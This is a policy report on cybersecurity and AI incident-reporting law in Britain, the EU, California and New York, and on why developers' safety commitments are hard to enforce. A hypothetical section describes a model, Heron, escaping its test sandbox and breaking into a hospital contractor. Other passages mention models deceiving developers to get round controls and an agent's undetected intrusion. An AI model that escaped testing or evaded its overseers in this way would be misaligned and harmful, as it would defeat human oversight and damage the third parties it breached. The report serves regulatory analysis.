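In October 2018, Britain published a voluntary code of practice for makers of consumer devices such as cameras, speakers and smart locks. Its first three guidelines were to avoid shared default passwords, give researchers a public way to report vulnerabilities, and keep software updated. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act made versions of these legally binding from 29 April 2024. Makers must also tell researchers when to expect a reply to a report and tell customers how long security updates will continue, although the law sets no minimum period for updates. Breaches can bring fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue.

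A reporting policy is easy to check for because it is either on a company's website or missing. Every year since 2018, the security consultancy Copper Horse has checked whether makers of popular devices around the world have one. In *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026) report the share of makers that offered researchers a way to contact them.

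| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7% | 13.3% | 18.9% | 21.6% | 27.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 40.5% |

From 2022, the share rose by about 4.5 percentage points a year, almost the same as the 4.4 points a year between 2018 and 2022. A projection made in 2022 had put the 2025 figure just short of 40%, very close to the actual result. The researchers had greatly enlarged their sample in 2023, which lowered that year's figure and made the next rise, from 24% to 36% in the year the law took effect, look steeper. In Rowe's *Consumer IoT product vulnerability disclosure*, however, John Moor of the IoT Security Foundation, which publishes the survey, attributes improvements to the regulation.

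The overall trend is therefore poor evidence that the law sped up adoption. The law might still have had an effect before it took force, since Britain had been consulting on legislation since 2019 and makers had time to prepare. New companies also keep entering the market. Of the 68 makers added to the sample in 2025, 16 (24%) had a policy, compared with about 43% of those already in it.

More specific evidence suggests that makers were responding to the law. Panesar and colleagues also check whether a maker has both a policy and a timetable for handling reports, a test they based on the act. The share of makers passing this test more than doubled in 2024 and reached 27.7% in 2025. Twenty makers that had failed both parts in 2024 passed both a year later. Some new policies mention the act, and others appear in the legal-compliance section of the company's website. A maker responding only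 to customers or to a general trend would have less reason to put its policy there.

The researchers also sample popular devices in shops and check whether their makers have a policy. The results below are calculated from their figures for each retailer.

| Shops sampled | Makers with a policy, 2024 | Makers with a policy, 2025 | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 73% | 86% | 13 |
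| Other European countries | 61% | 77% | 16 |
| United States | 45% | 78% | 32 |

British shops did best in both years, and every sampled maker at three of them had a policy in 2025. The largest improvement was in the United States, where the British law does not apply. Part of this rise probably comes from a change in method. The researchers looked at no more than 15 makers per shop in 2025 but had included 29 at Walmart in 2024, and less popular brands are less likely to have a policy. Another likely reason is that companies use one website for several countries, so a policy written for British customers also helps researchers elsewhere. The British law took effect before the 2024 survey, so the table leaves out any improvement in the months before the law.

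Other laws may also have contributed, since Australia adopted similar rules in 2025 and makers were preparing for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Buyers can have a strong influence even without a law. Of 48 makers of devices for businesses, 44 had a reporting policy, although the British act is aimed at consumer products. Business customers often ask suppliers about security before they buy, which shoppers rarely do.

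Public evidence of enforcement is scarce, and the survey suggests that the regulator still has work to do. In 2025, more than a year after the law took effect, 6 of 15 popular makers sampled at Amazon UK had no policy. The kitchen-appliance brand Tefal had one and printed its address in product manuals, but the link had stopped working. Other companies had let the file that directs researchers to their security contacts expire, in one case almost three years earlier. Counting policies does not show whether anyone reads the reports, and a company can satisfy a law of this kind cheaply with a web page. Handling the reports costs more. Of the 491 makers, 39 used a specialist such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to do it.

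The choice of companies also affects the results. Consumer Reports' *Who Ya’ Gonna Call?* looked at 75 makers of popular devices and found that 28% had no contact that was easy to find, compared with 59% in the 2025 survey. Surveying the makers themselves would not have resolved this difference. The UK government's *Cyber security of consumer IoT Infographic Summary of manufacturer survey* drew on only 33 businesses because far fewer makers took part than officials had expected.

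### The list of exploited flaws

In November 2021, CISA's Binding Operational Directive 22-01 created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of flaws that attackers have already used. The directive required US civilian agencies to fix each listed flaw, normally within two weeks if it was recently discovered and within six months if it was first recorded before 2021. CISA advised companies, hospitals and local governments to fix the same flaws but did not require them to.

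Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security by scanning their internet-facing systems, reported in 2024 that federal civilian agencies were 56% more likely than other organisations to fix a listed flaw by CISA's deadline. Across all organisations, most repairs came late. CISA reported in 2023 that agencies fixed listed flaws nine days faster on average than other flaws, though they might have hurried to fix flaws that attackers were already using even without an order.

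Factors other than the duty also affect the gap between agencies and other organisations. CISA scans agencies' systems and supplies many of them with monitoring tools, which may help them notice flaws sooner. The other organisations in Bitsight's data range from technology companies to small businesses with no security staff. But many companies follow the catalogue voluntarily, which narrows the gap and makes the directive seem less effective than it is.

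Agencies miss deadlines even under orders. An earlier directive, issued by the Department of Homeland Security in 2015, told them to fix critical vulnerabilities within 30 days. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Finds DHS Directives Effective in Helping Federal Agencies Address Cyber Risks* reports that they dealt with about 2,500 of 3,600 in that time, or 69%. The title of GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) suggests that the auditors were positive overall. But FCW's *CISA touts CDM, CyberStat as key cyber compliance tools* (2020) notes that they found the department did not always check whether agencies had complied.

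The directives are legally binding, but the penalties are weak. In 2018 Jeanette Manfra, then a senior cybersecurity official at the department, said it had no authority to fine agencies and would not disconnect them from the internet, according to FCW's *DHS grapples with cyber enforcement* (2019). The 2021 directive required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise late repairs, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Agencies still fixed listed flaws more reliably than organisations that had only received advice. Clear deadlines and a duty to report to an attentive overseer may therefore achieve a good deal without fines, at least inside a government, where officials answer to the same president and depend on the same budget office.

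The June 2026 order gave CISA 30 days to issue new directives to speed up the defence of civilian government systems. The White House also wanted the directives and accompanying guidance to expand the use of AI in defence. The June patching directive, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), came eight days after the order and bases the urgency of each repair on four questions:

1. Can anyone on the internet reach the affected system?
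2. Is the flaw in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

CISA answers the last three questions for every flaw that has a public number, and each agency answers the first. Tenable explains that under the 2021 rules, all listed flaws got the same treatment. Now an agency has to fix a listed flaw sooner on a public website than on a machine that outsiders cannot reach. This addresses the main problem with a uniform deadline, that staff spend time on a harmless case while a dangerous one waits. It also makes progress harder to measure, because a longer average repair time could mean that an agency is slow or that it is sensibly putting off minor repairs.

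The new directive affects some companies indirectly. It does not apply to contractors, but agencies must review their contracts with companies that run or support agency systems, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for adopting matching rules. A developer that sells AI to the government through an approved cloud service could therefore have to patch faster, even though CISA cannot give it orders.

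Starks (2026) reports in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* that a coalition wants CISA to issue a directive on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. Hackers had targeted this technology in attacks on the water sector that summer. Government auditors say that federal agencies have not taken the security steps already required for it, so a new directive might achieve little unless CISA checks the results.

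### What carries over to AI developers

The rules in these cases mostly required measures that security engineers already agreed on, and many would suit frontier developers with little change. A rule could require a developer to separate the servers that hold model weights from its office network, report a break-in within 24 hours and give outside researchers a contact for reporting flaws. Britain's voluntary AI code already contains some of these measures and could become law in the same way as the device code. Engineers agree much less about how to detect a model that deceives its testers, or how good at hacking a model must be before its developer should delay release. A binding rule on those questions could make companies follow a method that does not work.

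The small number of frontier developers would make supervision easier. TSA lost track of what many pipeline companies had done, but a regulator with six developers could assign a specialist to each. The small number would also make it harder to tell whether the rule worked. Researchers can calculate averages across 491 device makers and follow those that change, but in a group of six, one new chief executive or one stolen model could alter the overall result. Useful figures to record before the rule takes effect would include how many employees can copy the weights and how long the security team takes to notice a simulated theft.

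A small group of rich companies can also press harder for changes. Pipeline operators got their rules rewritten after working under them for a year. AI executives and advisers helped get the government's review period cut from 90 days to 30 before anyone had tried the longer period. The pipeline operators had a good technical argument, and AI companies may have one too, but officials with little experience of the technology will find it harder to tell whether an objection is reasonable or just self-serving.

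Frontier models change much faster than pipelines. TSA's outcome-based approach gives companies room to adopt new protections, but a developer that releases a model every six weeks could not wait for officials to approve a revised plan each time. CISA's catalogue is a better pattern because the duty stays the same while officials update the list. A law could require developers to run the current official tests before each release and let the testing body revise those tests without new legislation. CISA's task is easier because it adds a flaw after attackers have used it. A testing body would have to judge dangers that have not yet caused harm, which would give developers more grounds to dispute its decisions.

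The Colonial case also shows that rules written after an emergency can take a long time to get right. TSA issued its first directive in less than three weeks and the detailed one in about ten weeks, then spent another year making the detailed one workable. Officials could avoid some of that delay for AI by agreeing the technical details with developers beforehand and testing them in an exercise, as CISA did with its 2025 playbook, even if Congress is not yet ready to make them compulsory.

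## Binding rules that now apply to frontier developers

The European Union and California have binding rules in force for frontier developers, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. A cyber bill in its last stages in Britain's Parliament would let ministers regulate AI incidents. Several broader cyber laws also matter, but they mostly require the organisation that a model has harmed to report the incident.

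### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as having systemic risk if it is just as capable.

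Developers of these models must:

- evaluate them, including through tests in which people try to misuse or attack them;
- assess and reduce the risks they pose across the EU;
- protect the models, and the buildings and machines that hold them, from attack;
- report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, but it did not propose changing the dates for general-purpose models.

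The code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025, turns the requirement to report "without undue delay" into specific deadlines. A developer has two days to report that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code also asks developers to protect model weights from insiders and from attackers who lack a government's resources.

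Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the act either way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, so it must show by other means that it complies. The code therefore has more force than the Seoul commitments, because a company that abandons it still has legal duties to meet.

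The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers are too new to have much of a record. A fine within the first few months would be surprising because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply.

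### Where the Cyber Resilience Act reaches AI

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers product security. Manufacturers have had to report security problems since 11 September 2026 (Marrs, 2026, *The EU Cyber Resilience Act Starts Today*). They must report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting and any severe incident that affects a product's security. They send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72, through a shared platform that reaches a national response team and the EU's cyber agency, ENISA. *Cyber Resilience Act* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the new reporting as faster and more thorough than before. The act's other requirements, such as designing products securely, apply from December 2027.

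The act covers hardware and software that companies sell in the EU, and any remote computing those products need to work. It therefore covers a coding assistant that a programmer installs on a laptop, and a security camera that uses AI to recognise faces. If the assistant sends questions to the developer's servers, the act can cover those servers too. A chatbot that people use only through a website is generally a service and falls outside the act. It is less clear whether the act covers model weights that anyone can download, because it exempts free open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business, but a company may release weights free of charge to attract paying customers.

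A frontier developer may have to report a flaw in its desktop application to one set of officials and dangerous behaviour by the underlying model to another.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The main duties apply to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report before releasing a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The June 2026 order mostly leaves out internal use.

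Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition is narrow. It covers:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury;
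- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only from the larger developers. Violations include a developer breaking its own framework, so a once-voluntary promise can become enforceable. However, the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

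Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to narrow it, and its amended definitions closely follow California's. Large developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

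### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can replace state laws with a federal one, but members have repeatedly failed to agree on how. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and later that year an attempt to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill failed.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump then signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list state laws that the department considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some broadband funding. The order specifically mentions laws that might violate developers' freedom of speech by making them disclose information, and opponents could use that argument against SB 53. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would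 override many state rules.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Unless Congress or a court blocks these laws, developers must comply with SB 53 now and with the RAISE Act from January. Smaller states that depend on the federal money may still hesitate to pass similar laws.

### The federal rule for critical infrastructure

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) directed CISA to write a rule requiring companies to report serious attacks. CISA's 2024 proposal would give them 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. It would cover about 316,000 organisations in sectors such as energy, health and information technology, so it would probably include the largest AI developers.

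CISA missed the October 2025 deadline Congress set for the final CIRCIA rule and named May 2026 as its new target. It then announced more public meetings on how to lighten the rule's burden. Nobody has to file a CIRCIA report until the rule takes effect.

CIRCIA, the 2022 act, sets no fixed fine. If a company fails to report, CISA can ask it for information, then issue a subpoena and have the Justice Department take it to court. The act also stops regulators from punishing a company based solely on its report, which addresses one of the worries about the voluntary system the Super Intelligence Force is setting up. But the act applies to the organisation that suffers an attack, and has no specific provision for a company whose model carried one out.

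### Britain's bill and its late clause on AI

Britain has had cyber rules for essential services such as hospitals, water and energy since 2018. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend them to data centres and managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' computer systems). It would also let regulators designate "critical suppliers" on which essential services depend. Ministers introduced the bill on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The bill had no clause on AI when it was introduced.

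Organisations would have to notify their regulator within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The NCSC would also receive the reports, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Data centres, managed service providers and some digital services would then have to identify and warn customers likely to have been harmed. The duty would also cover incidents that compromise a system's security without interrupting its service, which matters for AI because an agent may get into a network and quietly read files.

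In February 2026 the opposition Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer moved an amendment to add unfamiliar failures of machine-learning systems, including those whose effects somebody had prevented, to the clause on incident reports (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). Ministers took up a similar idea eight months later. On 12 October the AI minister told the Commons that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The Cabinet Office said the government would explore using the bill to protect essential services from a loss of control, in which an autonomous system evades human oversight, and would look at how to identify and report near misses.

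The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help officials understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Another change would limit international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the AI clause as much wider than incident reporting. On her reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalise those that refuse.

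AISI's access to new models depends on developers and the US government. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from the latest models. By October AISI had resumed its work, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British legal power would give AISI a claim to access that doesn't depend on goodwill, but an American company could hardly obey a British order if its own government forbade it.

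The bill was not yet law when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December. Even after the bill passes, the AI clause will do little until ministers consult industry and make secondary legislation. These are detailed regulations that Parliament can reject but usually cannot amend. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that compulsory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered, what counted as "frontier" and how the government defined an incident.

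### The duties side by side

The penalties in the table are maximums, and where it gives both a sum and a percentage, the higher one applies.

| Rule | Who is covered | What they must report | How fast | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
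| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software products sold in the EU | Vulnerabilities under attack; severe incidents affecting a product's security | 24 hours, then 72 hours | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million |
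| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| CIRCIA (as proposed in 2024) | About 316,000 organisations in critical infrastructure | Substantial cyber incidents; ransom payments | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransoms | No fixed fine; subpoena and court action |
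| UK bill | Essential services, some digital services, managed service providers, data centres, critical suppliers | Significant incidents; AI incidents still to be defined | 24 hours, then 72 hours | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for serious breaches, as introduced |

For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the largest fine under the EU AI Act would be $600 million. California could fine the same developer at most $1 million for a single violation, or 0.005% of its revenue. The American laws therefore depend much more on publicity and on a company's wish to stay on good terms with officials.

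### One incident under every law

Suppose an AI model called Heron has been on sale worldwide since June 2027. On Monday 6 September its American developer tests Heron's hacking ability with the safeguards off. Heron finds a gap in the test environment, reaches the internet and breaks into a company that runs computer systems for hospitals in Britain, Germany and the United States. It gets in through an unknown flaw in a third company's remote-login program. It copies some passwords and staff records, but no hospital loses service and nobody is hurt. The developer's staff notice on Thursday 9 September and telephone the hospitals' contractor at noon.

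The developer's clearest duty is to the AI Office in Brussels. If it signed the code and the breach counts as serious, its first report is due within five days, by Tuesday 14 September. A developer that had not signed the code would still have to report a serious incident without undue delay, but it could argue that this breach did not qualify. The act's definition lists deaths, disrupted infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to property, and the breach does not clearly fit any of them. The best argument for counting it as serious is that records were copied, since EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right.

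The answer would be less clear if Heron had done this in March, before its release. The AI Act does not apply to testing before a model goes on the market unless the test is in real-world conditions, and Heron's testers had meant to keep it in a closed environment. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 reportedly involved an unreleased model, so this exemption could cover the kind of incident that has worried governments most.

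California would probably receive no report, because nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Heron did not deceive its developer. New York's definition leads to the same result. The developer might mention the episode in the summary of internal-use risks it regularly sends to California, and the attorney general could ask whether the developer had followed its published framework.

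The contractor has more duties, although it did nothing to cause the breach. If the UK bill is in force, it must notify its regulator by noon on Friday, send a fuller report by noon on Sunday, and copy both to the NCSC. It must then warn the hospitals concerned. Germany's rules implementing NIS2, the EU's directive on essential services, set a similar timetable. If CIRCIA's rule has taken effect as proposed and the contractor is large enough, it should report to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a substantial incident has happened.

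The Cyber Resilience Act requires the maker of the login program to report within 24 hours if a "malicious actor" has exploited a flaw in it. It is debatable whether an AI model that escaped from a test counts as a malicious actor. A cautious company would report anyway, because criminals may soon find the same flaw.

If Heron had instead shut down a hospital's systems and a patient had died, California would require the developer to report it within 15 days and New York within 72 hours. Under the EU code, the developer would have two days to report the disruption. The state laws require reports of disasters, but reporting a near miss remains mostly voluntary.

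All these deadlines start when somebody becomes aware of an incident, so none of them requires a company to look for incidents. Baker pointed out that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal took months to be detected and disclosed. She wants reporting duties paired with live monitoring of what agents do. Otherwise, a developer with poor monitoring could meet every deadline and still warn the victim far too late.

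### Early signs of an effect

The laws have had their most visible effect on the documents developers publish. In December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it. Two months later the company dropped its older promise to pause development. SB 53 did not prevent this, because it requires a developer to have and follow a framework but does not require the framework to include a pause.

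The wording of these frameworks matters because a loosely written one gives the attorney general less to enforce. In an early dispute over wording, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act on its own for long periods, and that it had no evidence that this one could. The group could not sue, because only the attorney general can bring a case.

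From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incident reports it receives, which should improve the available evidence. A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that models had caused little harm, that developers had failed to notice it, or that the definition of an incident was too narrow.

### Cost, overlap and rules that age

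Companies' first complaint is about cost. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cost $2.6 billion over 11 years, including the government's own expenses, or about $8,000 per covered organisation. That is trivial for a frontier developer but less so for a small utility. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly avoid this problem by reserving their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

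Users may also have to wait longer for new models. Smith cites GovAI research which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She argues that Britain, which has no general-purpose frontier developer of its own, can't risk putting companies off. The figures predate the AI clause, and they don't show how many delays were due to AI law rather than, say, privacy law, or how long the delays lasted. A fortnight's wait matters much less than a refusal to release. Still, a bank without the latest model may find flaws in its systems later than an attacker does, so delays are a more serious concern for security tools than for most other products.

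The complaint about overlap is stronger. *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze* (Flack, 2026) reports that many security chiefs are dealing with EU and UK regimes at once. In the Heron case, the contractor's staff would be filling in forms for several authorities in the same three days they had to change every hospital's passwords. Legislators have begun to respond. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under several EU laws. CIRCIA would excuse a company that had already sent a substantially similar report to another federal agency that has an agreement with CISA, and California can accept an equivalent federal report in place of its own. None of these measures lets a company file one report for EU, UK and US authorities. A common form would be an easy improvement, because most of these authorities ask for the same basic facts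 in the first day or two.

Technical critics worry most that thresholds based on training operations will become outdated. These thresholds made sense when more computing reliably meant more ability, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A model trained with just under 10^26 operations in 2027 may hack better than any 2025 model above that threshold, and SB 53 would not cover it. The EU can respond by designating individual models or changing its threshold without a new act. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

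Britain has gone furthest in leaving details to later regulations, which ministers can rewrite as models change. Smith objects that this gives ministers wide powers after very little debate. She expected 26 October to be the only real chance to scrutinise the clause. The House of Lords' National Resilience Committee made nearly the opposite complaint about the bill as a whole. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reports that the committee wanted wider regulation and better-funded regulators, and noted that legislation was not keeping pace with the threats. The bill has been in development for more than five years, so if every technical detail had been fixed at the start, it would describe the AI of 2021. Parliament could meet much of Smith's objection by writing the purpose and limits of the powers into the act, and requiring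 ministers to publish and consult on each set of regulations before they take effect.

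## Why commitments are hard to enforce

Suppose a developer has promised to finish its safety tests before it releases a model, and then learns that the tests need another month. It can wait, or it can release the model and hope that nobody finds out. Economists who study law enforcement use a simple model for choices like this. The developer has a financial reason to keep the promise when

*c* < *p* × *s* + *r*

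where *c* is the cost of keeping the promise, *p* is the chance that someone discovers a breach, *s* is the penalty the company can expect after discovery, and *r* is the private benefit of complying. The penalty includes lost customers as well as fines, and it is an average that counts the cases in which nobody acts. If a regulator would impose a $150 million fine in only one case out of three, *s* is $50 million. A good reputation that a company earns by complying belongs in *r*, and the damage to its name after discovery belongs in *s*.

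### A one-month delay

The amounts below are invented and in millions of dollars. The developer has no close rival in the first two rows and shares the market with one in the last two.

| Case (invented numbers) | *c* | *p* | *s* | *r* | *p* × *s* + *r* | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 20% | 150 | 40 | 70 | Releases early |
| Better detection | 100 | 50% | 150 | 40 | 115 | Waits |
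| The rival also waits | 50 | 20% | 150 | 40 | 70 | Waits |
| The rival releases | 180 | 50% | 150 | 40 | 115 | Releases early |

In the starting case, the developer waits only if the chance of discovery is above (*c* − *r*) ÷ *s*, which is 40%. The rival's choice affects the result more than better detection does. If both companies wait, each gives up its half of a month's profit, and both keep the promise even though detection is poor. If the rival releases, the company that waits also loses customers who switch and don't return, so it needs a 93% chance of discovery to make waiting worthwhile.

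A company may therefore intend to keep a promise but break it once it expects a competitor to break its own. The US administration makes a similar argument about countries. Johnson (2026), in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*, reports that Trump and his officials have consistently cited fears of Chinese dominance when pushing for fewer rules. A Chinese developer that has promised nothing raises *c* for American companies only to the extent that their customers would switch to it.

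No company knows these numbers precisely, and some executives will keep a promise even at a loss because they think it's the right thing to do. The model is mainly useful for working out what a proposed reform would change.

### Whether anyone can prove a breach

Vague wording, such as "aim to" convene a board committee in the September 2026 accord, lowers *p* even when a company acts publicly. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds the same weakness in a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. Its rules on evaluation, liability and whistleblowers rely on the term "severe risk", which the proposal never defines.

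Under that proposal, a developer would also write its own safety framework, report on its compliance with it, and decide what to redact. An annual audit would not catch omissions from the report, because the auditor would only check whether the developer had complied with its framework. Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, wants Congress to specify what the reports must contain and how often they are due. Developers would file an unredacted copy confidentially with a regulator, and someone outside the company would settle disputes about redactions.

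Secret tests limit who can discover that a developer has broken a commitment. If a developer ignores a finding from the classified cyber benchmark, NSA officials may know within days, but customers and investors know neither the threshold nor the score. The developer then loses no business and faces only the penalty that officials choose to impose in private.

Sometimes the developer itself does not know that an incident has happened. McKinney and Python (2026) write in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that developers did not notice most of the year's incidents until long afterwards, because they monitored their tests poorly. An outside auditor who relies on a company's logs will not find an intrusion that is missing from them.

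### Auditors whom the audited company pays

The accord's signatories must hire external auditors, and each company chooses and pays its own, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that measured this effect at 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired private firms to check their pollution. For about half of the 473, chosen at random, the researchers and the state regulator assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements.

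Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories they visited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Engineers could also check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again, but nobody has a comparable way to measure whether a company's controls would stop a deceptive model. Still, the experiment is unusually direct evidence that auditors report more honestly when the company they inspect does not choose them. AI developers could copy the method cheaply by paying into a common fund.

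Khan also recommends rotating auditors or having someone other than the developer choose them, but notes that few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer. OpenAI's proposal would have CAISI certify private assessors and help build the profession. The US government already uses private assessors for cloud services because there are too many services for officials to check. Khan argues that, with only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the assessments themselves, sooner and with less risk of a conflict of interest. Government assessors would need protection from a different conflict, because some agencies want to use the models they would be judging.

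### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work within their organisations. Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The table compares these arrangements with the federal examiners proposed in the policy paper *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026).

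| Arrangement | Who examines | What they can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR | Much of what an employee can see | Their own reports; Anthropic cannot veto them but can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Whatever falls within each group's agreed scope | Their own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
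| November 2026 proposal | A team of federal examiners | All facilities and models, while models are being built | Not specified |

These arrangements should make broken commitments more likely to be discovered, particularly for models that a company uses internally but has not released. An evaluator with an employee's access may hear engineers complain about a skipped test months before it appears in any document. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish, so the company's arrangement depends heavily on six people.

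The right to delay publication matters more in this industry than in most because models are replaced quickly. If a developer releases a model every six weeks and an evaluator's criticism appears three months after a release, customers will already be using a successor. Redactions are harder to judge, because a reader cannot tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contained a trade secret or an embarrassing result. Evaluators could reduce that doubt by stating publicly when they disagreed with a redaction, without revealing what it covered.

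METR works with both companies, so it can compare them. But losing access to either would damage its work, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses.

Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners have similar access, but the law guarantees it, and their agency can order a bank to change its practices. METR can publish its findings, whereas bank examiners normally keep theirs confidential. But METR cannot order Anthropic to change its practices, and it has access only because Anthropic allows it.

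Examiners with legal powers may still achieve little if nobody uses those powers. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Khan distinguishes a "detection layer" of audits and disclosure from a "consequence layer" that determines what happens next, and considers the consequence layer less developed in OpenAI's proposal.

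### Existing penalties for a broken promise

No American law punishes a company simply for breaking a public pledge, but several laws can apply if the pledge misled someone. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the video-call company Zoom had deceived users by promising end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could unlock their meetings. Zoom paid no fine but agreed in a settlement to run a security programme with regular outside reviews. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek large sums if the company later breaks a settlement. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaching a 2012 privacy settlement.

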